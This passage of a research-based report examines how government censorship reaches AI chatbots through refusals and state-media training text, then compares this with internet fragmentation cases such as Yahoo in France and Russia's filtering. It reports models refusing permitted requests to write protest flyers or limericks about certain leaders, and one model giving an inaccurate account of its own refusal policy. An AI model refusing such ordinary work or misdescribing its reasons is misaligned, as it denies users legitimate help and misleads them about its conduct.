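| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A developer can therefore build a capable model without this gap. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast were also the most willing to write about violence, so their zeros may partly reflect how rarely they refuse anything. GPT-5.2 is a more useful example because it refused fairly often but treated the two groups of governments almost equally.

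### The reasons models gave for refusing

Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer about the King of Thailand on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to the monarch. DeepSeek-V3 warned that a flyer about the Saudi government might break Saudi law and interfere in a sovereign state. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it could not help.

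In other refusals, the model cited a general policy that it did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer about Turkey's president and said in one refusal, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause, but that explanation can still mislead the user. Someone who asked Claude only about Turkey would probably believe that it treated all leaders alike.

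### Why the cause is unknown

The researchers saw only the models' outputs, so they could not tell whether the gap came from the training text, later safety training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the work, suggests in the summary *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

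When models did answer the opinion questions, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, but more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against them. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, yet it advised against supporting China's Communist Party, citing human rights abuses. Of 232 answers that opposed protests in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about permissive places. This looks more like caution than sympathy for the regimes. The two DeepSeek models are an exception, since they opposed every protest against the Chinese authorities and usually answered the opinion questions in those authorities' favour.

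Taiwan's results suggest that local law alone does not explain the refusals. Taiwan does not punish political criticism, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% about the other permissive places. Models may have learned to avoid subjects that seem politically sensitive, even where the law permits criticism.

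The wording of the flyer request is a more serious problem. It began "There is a protest in" followed by Thailand or China, and it did not say that the user was in Australia. A cautious model could have treated it as coming from someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. The study warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might struggle to get material about China, but its flyer request did not describe that situation. Limericks are a fairer test because they involve no protest, but the headline figures combine them with flyers, which models refused more often. Even if the refusals were meant to protect the user, a model could have written the flyer and explained the danger.

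The study has other limits. The researchers chose the ten places by hand, and with so few, the size of the effect is uncertain. They estimate that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1. They also tested models through cloud services with the extra safety filters turned off, so the results may not match what people see in the companies' own apps. The study's separate breakdown for Taiwan seems to list several models under the wrong names. It shows a 25% refusal rate for Gemini 3 Flash, although according to the text this model never refused.

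Companies have added little to the debate. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the Associated Press emailed several of them for comment on the study, but it includes no replies.

### What governments and companies disclose

The Board also tried to find out whether governments were asking for such refusals. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether each agency had sought users' prompts or the models' answers, or had told companies which facts or opinions their models should include or avoid.

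No agency supplied the information. Most said they held none or had no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any, and India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence. These answers don't show that governments are applying pressure, and some agencies may have had nothing to disclose. None of the five countries is among those the Board classed as restrictive.

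Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, and that policy refers to human rights. But Asare-Kyei finds almost no information about what governments ask companies to change in a model's answers.

Calvet-Bademunt (2026) reports in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that governments often control AI through older laws, such as those on national security, and that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide. A company that writes one policy to satisfy its strictest market could restrict users everywhere without any government asking it to.

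### From state news to training text

State restrictions can also reach users through training text, which requires no contact between a government and a company. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reports six connected studies and was published in *Nature* in May 2026. Five of the studies concern China, where the state both removes and supplies news. The researchers combined 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

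They compared this material with about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the state material. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. A similar search for text from Chinese Wikipedia turned up a twelfth as many matches. Of the documents that matched the state material, 12% came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

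This result doesn't show what any company used for training. To test commercial models, the researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state material and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The companies therefore probably trained on state material, but the memorised phrases don't show that this training changed the opinions the models express.

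### The pretraining experiment

To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an openly available model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its first stage of training. Different copies received scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same training in English on how to answer questions. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's.

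After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

Because the researchers controlled each copy's training text, this experiment is causal evidence that state news can shift a model, and that scripted news does so more than ordinary Chinese text. The size of the effect on commercial models is less certain. Llama 2 is small and old, although the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. They also added the state news late in training, when new text tends to have more influence.

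The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. It was largest in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and second largest in Japanese.

### Chinese, English and 37 other countries

Waight and colleagues then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions it was 52.8%, close to chance. With AI judges, the figures for China questions were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

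These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, since the researchers varied nothing else. They cannot establish that state media causes the difference, because Chinese writing that no official influenced may still be more favorable to China than English writing is. The Llama experiment makes state media a more plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can remove it from a commercial model's training text and measure the effect.

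The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to favour the government more in the national language than in English. In those with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers compared the answers with those in Spanish or Chinese instead of English. They note that this is only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much independent writing exists in their languages.

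All these audits used models that are now old, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country study with newer ones. State news might also help explain why models in the eight-language test described earlier accepted limits on rights more readily in Chinese, though neither study tested that link.

According to the Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots this way, but they expect governments to try if they haven't already. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's questions about the research.

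### One universal model or many local ones

Both studies weaken the case for relying on a single universal model. A Chinese speaker in Toronto who asks about China's political system may get an answer shaped by officials in Beijing, with no sign of their influence. Banning every regional version would not change that answer, because the influence is in the shared training text.

Localization could help limit the reach of state restrictions. A Taiwanese developer might give more weight to Taiwan's own press and produce a model that describes Chinese politics more independently than a global one does. A regional version can weaken or protect a norm such as free expression, depending on who controls the local text and rules.

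Local control can also make the problem much worse. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company built under Chinese regulation, and found that DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of questions. State media's indirect influence on American models is weaker, but it reaches people who never chose a Chinese product.

### Would labelled local versions contain the problem?

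Suppose a company offers a Thai version of its chatbot, openly labelled as following Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy, and tells users when that law affects an answer. The restriction would then apply only to the Thai version, and the company would have less reason to build the same caution into the model it sells in Australia. Social media companies already do something similar when they block some posts only in the country whose law forbids them.

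A label doesn't remove the scripted articles from the web, however, so any developer can still collect them as training text. Local versions are also sometimes used abroad. DeepSeek lets anyone download the models in the Board's study, and the Board accessed them through an American company's cloud service. An Australian app could use one of these models without its users knowing, so a label would protect them only if each business that used the model passed the label on.

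Labels could also make bad laws look acceptable. The UN Human Rights Committee considers laws that punish criticism of a government incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A company that offers compliance with such a law as a standard product makes it easier for the next government to ask for the same. Even with a label explaining why, people in Thailand still can't get help with a satirical poem about the king.

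The label leaves users better off if the company would otherwise obey the law silently. But if the company could have resisted the law or obeyed it more narrowly, the labelled version may restrict more than it had to. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* suggests that governments investing in sovereign AI should judge restrictions by a three-part test of legality, aim and necessity, much like the one the Strasbourg court applied in Handyside's case. A ban on mocking a king would probably fail that test even with a label, so labels are worth requiring only in addition to the test.

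### The Board's remedies

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to take five steps:

- disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training to release and afterwards
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a legal restriction, company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction
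- look for restrictions that a model has learned by accident, and correct them
- explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models

The Oversight Board issues binding recommendations only to Meta, so its study is advisory for the other companies (The Next Web, *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, 2026).

A company can't notify users of a restriction it doesn't know about, and the models' own explanations are too unreliable to replace such notices. Searching for accidental restrictions is therefore the most important of the five steps. It is also fairly easy, since a company can send the same request about many different leaders and compare the refusals.

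Training text is harder to correct. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who worked on neither study, told the Associated Press that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Blocking government websites would miss most of the copies that Waight and colleagues found. Ordinary deduplication would not be enough either, because the makers of CulturaX had already done that. Developers would need to find documents that share long passages but differ elsewhere, and decide how much weight to give them. Some of those documents may quote official language to criticise it.

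### Guiding Principle 23

The Board bases its advice on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject, presented them to the UN in March 2011 after six years of work. The Human Rights Council endorsed them later that year (Backer 2024, *The UNGP*). The principles cover victims' access to a remedy as well as the duties of states and companies described earlier. Principle 19 extends a company's responsibility to harms linked to it through business relationships. For a model developer, these would include harms from products that its customers build.

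According to the text in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, when local law conflicts with human rights, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". They should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance.

The principle does not excuse a company for refusing to help an Australian write a poem mocking the King of Thailand for Australian readers. Unless Thai law also applies to what the company tells people in Australia, no requirement conflicts with the company's responsibility to respect free expression, and that responsibility applies in full.

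The company faces a real conflict when the user is in Bangkok, and Principle 23 does not specify exactly how to respond. BIICL, a London institute for international and comparative law, lists several options: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. To comply in a different way, the company might decline to write the poem but explain what the law punishes, what the covenant protects and why the UN committee objects to such laws. If Thai law banned that explanation too, the company would have to choose among the harder options.

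## What internet fragmentation suggests about national AI values

Governments and companies had much the same dispute over web pages long before chatbots. In the 1990s, many people thought the internet would make national borders matter less. By the 2010s, many feared it would break up into national networks. Enough time has passed to check both forecasts, which helps in judging similar ones about AI.

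### Three kinds of internet fragmentation

Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, sorted 28 examples into three kinds:

- *Technical fragmentation* occurs when conditions in the underlying infrastructure keep computers from exchanging data reliably.
- *Governmental fragmentation* occurs when state policies stop people from using the internet to create, share or find information, for example by blocking a news site.
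- *Commercial fragmentation* occurs when business practices have that effect, as when a company shows content only in certain countries.

Drake and colleagues did not count different cultures or languages as fragmentation, calling them "simply sources of difference". A government may cite its culture as a reason to block a site, but only the block fragments the internet. By this standard, many divergent answers from regional chatbots would not count as fragmentation. Engineers have a stricter ideal, in which the same action produces the same result wherever the user is. That ideal suits delivering data, but a chatbot that gave everyone the same emergency phone number would be dangerous.

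The paper also distinguishes people who separate themselves from the open internet, for instance with a firewall, from governments that cut off others without their consent. A believer who chooses a religious chatbot separates only themselves, but a ministry that makes that chatbot the only one available imposes it on everyone else in the country.

### Mueller's counter-thesis

In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, Mueller argues that most of what people call fragmentation is better called "alignment" (unrelated to AI alignment), the attempt to fit a global network into the territories of states. Governments filter content to match local law, require companies to keep data in the country, and favour local suppliers. The network stays connected because all its parts use the same protocols, the technical rules for addressing and delivering data.

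Mueller expected this to last because of *network effects*, which make a network more useful as more people join it. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, a review of Mueller's book, Hill explains that part of the network is less useful than the whole, and that people have little reason to switch to an alternative few others use. Mueller therefore predicted that national internet projects in Iran, Russia and China would never cause a systemic technical break.

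Mueller thought that aligning the internet with national borders destroyed much of the value of open communication, and found that the pressure to do so came from Brazil, Germany and the United States as well as from authoritarian governments.

### The French Yahoo ruling

In 2000, a Jewish students' union and a league against racism and antisemitism sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such objects was an offence under French law. In May the judge ordered Yahoo to make access from France impossible, and Yahoo replied that no technology could do this.

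The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (November 2000) reports three experts' findings. French internet providers in the main trade association served 87% of home users and gave about 80% of their connections an identifiably French address. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 70%, the share of French users Yahoo could locate. Asking the rest to declare their nationality would bring the success rate close to 90%.

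Vinton Cerf, one of the experts, who later co-wrote the fragmentation paper, doubted that declarations were feasible. Users could lie, many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and it was unclear why a French order should require people in other countries to answer it.

The judge thought imperfect filtering was good enough. Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France, so it could tell where at least some of its visitors were. Yahoo had three months to comply before a penalty of 100,000 francs a day began.

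Yahoo then sued the French groups in California. A judge there held in 2001 that the First Amendment barred enforcing the order in the United States, according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, a United Nations summary of the litigation. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2006 and ordered the case dismissed, though no majority of its judges agreed on why.

Yahoo had already banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, while denying that the French order was the reason. If the order did influence Yahoo, a French rule stopped sales that were legal in the United States. The judge had required only that Yahoo block access from France, but had also remarked that a general ban would cost it very little.

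### *Google v. CNIL* and worldwide removal

The European right to be forgotten raised the question of whether a region's rules apply beyond its borders. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove links from every version of its search engine, and fined it €100,000 for refusing. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law required removal only from the versions for EU member states. Google also had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links through a foreign version.

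The court's adviser had warned against a worldwide duty to remove content. Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten* reports the adviser's concern that less democratic regimes might use the precedent to censor the web. The judges also imposed no worldwide duty, but a national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information, because EU law does not prohibit it. A government that wants to censor the web could cite that exception.

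### Filtering in China and Russia

China blocks foreign sites at its borders and makes domestic companies police their own platforms. From 2006, Google offered a censored search engine there that notified users when it had removed results. In 2010 it stopped censoring and sent Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, but China's filters could still restrict that site, so the move did not give them access to the missing pages.

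According to The Kyiv Independent, the Kremlin is now trying to emulate China's system. The key step was the "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019. The law created a central control room and required every telecommunications operator to install state filtering equipment, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026).

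The government said it needed the law in case other countries cut Russia off. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) concludes that the state may not have fully achieved that aim but has gained a powerful tool for censorship. Internet providers used to block sites from a public list. Officials can now block sites directly, including ones that aren't on the list. Someone in Russia who tries to open Human Rights Watch's own site sees a message saying that the connection timed out and suggesting they try again later. The message hides the censorship from the user, as a chatbot does when it leaves something out without saying so.

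Many Russians get around the blocks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through servers abroad. *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, puts downloads of the five most popular VPNs at 9.2 million in March 2026, fourteen times as many as a year earlier. But Human Rights Watch cites estimates that about half the population does not know how to use a VPN, and since March 2024 Russia has banned spreading information about ways around the blocks. Two neighbours with the same internet provider can therefore have very different access to foreign news.

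The restrictions have tightened this year. *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes tests of "whitelists" that let people open only approved sites and services. Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, though the count comes from a VPN provider, which has an interest in the subject. Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs* reports that in late October a ministry was considering routing all foreign traffic through the state's filters and capping each person's use of it. The ministry said it was too early to know which measures would survive.

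### What the forecasters got right and wrong

Servers, staff and customers are all in some country, which the people who expected a borderless internet overlooked. A country's courts can fine a company that has money there, and the state can order local network operators to block the company.

The technical break that some people expected has also not happened so far. Drake and colleagues quote Fadi Chehadé, then head of ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. He warned that without an agreement on governance "this year", the internet might fragment, perhaps with tariffs at the borders. The United States gave up its supervisory role over ICANN in 2016, and no rival system of names has replaced the global one, perhaps partly because of such warnings.

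Mueller's technical prediction has held up better. Russia's networks still use the common protocols, and even the proposed cap would limit foreign traffic without making it incompatible. But a person restricted to a whitelist has lost most of the internet, even if the network remains compatible. Drake and colleagues came closer to identifying this problem when they listed content blocking and strategies for "national Internet segments" among the ten issues that most needed watching.

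Cerf was right that users could hide their location, as millions of Russians now do. But most users don't bother, so companies routinely use location to decide what people see, and restrictions that are easy to evade can still work on most people.

### What carries over to AI

An early dispute over ChatGPT closely followed the pattern of the web cases. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding age checks and clearer privacy information. Italy had used access to its own market as leverage, but one of the resulting changes applied across Europe, where OpenAI gave people a form for keeping their data out of training.

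A government could threaten to exclude a chatbot unless it stopped discussing women's rights, and the company might find it cheaper to change the chatbot everywhere, as Yahoo did with its auctions. Companies can also cut people off by leaving a country, and even when they leave on principle, the effect on users can be much like that of a ban. Human Rights Watch notes that some foreign sites withdrew from Russia because of sanctions and political pressure after the invasion of Ukraine.

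### Where the comparison fails

Mueller's best reason for optimism about the internet is that network effects hold it together, but these effects do little to keep chatbots alike. A Brazilian can email a Korean only if their networks share protocols, whereas a Brazilian's chatbot works just as well if Koreans use a different one. Models resemble each other mainly because they are trained on much of the same text, and cheap fine-tuning can undo that resemblance.

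Millions of people publish web pages, so a reader who loses access to one site can often find the same facts on another. But only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and changing one of these models can alter answers on every subject for a large part of the world. However, a few companies are easier to monitor and hold to a shared minimum standard than millions of publishers.

A web page can also be removed without changing other pages. The Paris judge could single out auctions of Nazi objects, and Google can hide a link in France while showing it in Canada. A model's values are spread through its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody can delete one attitude as cleanly as one page. A company that trains a restriction into the weights of its only model imposes it on everyone. If it uses a filter or a standing instruction instead, it can confine the restriction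 to one country, as the European court expected of Google. This is a strong reason to prefer filters and instructions when the law requires a restriction.

Finally, people can download some models and run them on their own computers. A state can block a foreign server, but it can't easily remove a file that thousands of people have copied. During an internet shutdown, a student in Samara could still ask a model on a laptop what the covenants guarantee. The answer might be out of date, and the model might still apply its maker's restrictions when used abroad, as DeepSeek's can.

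### China's rules for generative AI

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits them from generating content that incites people to subvert state power or that damages the country's image. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex, and to make their services more accurate. On paper, the measures partly overlap with two of the candidate floors described earlier, non-discrimination and truthfulness.

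The official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom and equality, words that also appear in the UDHR. The tests show more clearly what the rule requires. Under a technical document from February 2024, developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which had to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. The document became the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025.

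China's rules require developers to teach a model acceptable political answers as well as refusals, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The rules therefore create a divergent standard with pass marks, and the required refusals can also reduce access to information.

Since September 2025, China has also required providers to label AI-generated content, and amendments to its Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI in January 2026. The 2023 measures do not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad, but if the company releases the same weights everywhere, those users still get a model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators.

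### National model programmes elsewhere

Many other governments support national or regional models, mostly to serve local languages and reduce dependence on foreign companies. The UAE's reported work with OpenAI is unusual because one participant hoped the model would follow a political line.

Switzerland's Apertus, released by public universities in September 2025, comes with open weights and documentation of its training data. Its makers also wrote a charter, based on Swiss constitutional values, for handling contested questions. Critics can read the charter and test the model against it. Singapore's SEA-LION project serves the languages of Southeast Asia and has built versions on models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. These versions may inherit attitudes from the companies that trained the original models.

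A national AI model adds to people's choices as long as they can still use others. Russia has restricted that kind of choice in messaging apps, where officials promoted the state-backed MAX in the name of "digital sovereignty" while the authorities blocked WhatsApp. If a government funds a chatbot and then blocks its rivals, the block is better evidence of fragmentation than the funding.

### Agreements that might hold norms together

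The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) is a treaty binding on the states that ratify it. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks in some other way. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed, though signing alone does not bind them to carry out its terms. China, India, Russia and all the African states were absent from the negotiations.

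UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has much wider support. All 193 countries that were then UNESCO members, including China and Russia, adopted it. It puts human rights at the centre of AI policy and rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance. It is not legally binding, and Russia's conduct since then suggests that it does little to constrain a determined government. Citizens can still quote it to officials whose governments approved it. The United States was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of this month.

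On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The call does not bind any state or company. A framework could include the governments missing from the European treaty, but they might demand language that favours state control in return. Drake and colleagues count international frameworks "intended to legitimize restrictive practices" as a form of fragmentation. They also describe how, in 2015, China's president, Xi Jinping, defended each country's right to choose its own model of internet regulation. A treaty that applied the same principle to AI might secure agreement among states by giving up minimum human rights protections.

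Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008. By then, Yahoo had faced years of criticism because its Chinese business gave police data that helped imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Member companies promise to interpret government demands narrowly, challenge those that violate free expression or privacy, and accept periodic outside assessments. The promises bind only members, and no Chinese AI developer is among them. They were also a response to demands to remove content or hand over data, which usually leave a written record. If a ministry discusses a chatbot's "tone" with a supplier, an assessor may have much less to examine.

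### Signs to watch for

The internet cases suggest how an outsider could tell the three senses of fragmentation apart.

| Sense | What an observer would find | Closest internet case |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent answers | Replies differ with local law or custom, but follow-up questions bring out the same facts and rights | Yahoo showing French advertisements to visitors from France |
| Divergent standards | One region's marking guide passes an answer that another's fails, for reasons other than local facts | Nazi memorabilia, legal to sell in the United States and an offence to display in France |
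| Lost access | Even direct questions do not reveal that a right exists, and other sources are hard to reach | The false "timed out" message on Human Rights Watch's site |

To test whether two regional versions of an AI model are judged by different standards, researchers could take 100 answers from each and mark all 200 with both versions' marking guides, telling the markers which country each user lives in. If nearly every answer gets the same result under both guides, only the answers differ. If 60 answers fail under one guide but pass under the other, the standards differ too. If a developer refused to release the guides, that would itself be a reason for concern.

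To measure lost access, researchers could have volunteers in each country ask follow-up questions like those suggested earlier, then count how many volunteers learn which treaty applies and how to use it. The volunteers should include people who have never used a VPN, because testing only technically skilled users would miss most of the loss in a country like Russia.

Early warning signs would include a government forbidding chatbots to disclose omissions, moving from published rules to private requests, blocking the global version of a chatbot once a local one exists, or punishing people for explaining how to reach the alternatives. Russia has already done the last of these with the web, and by April 2025 its regulator claimed to have blocked at least 8,700 websites for carrying such explanations.
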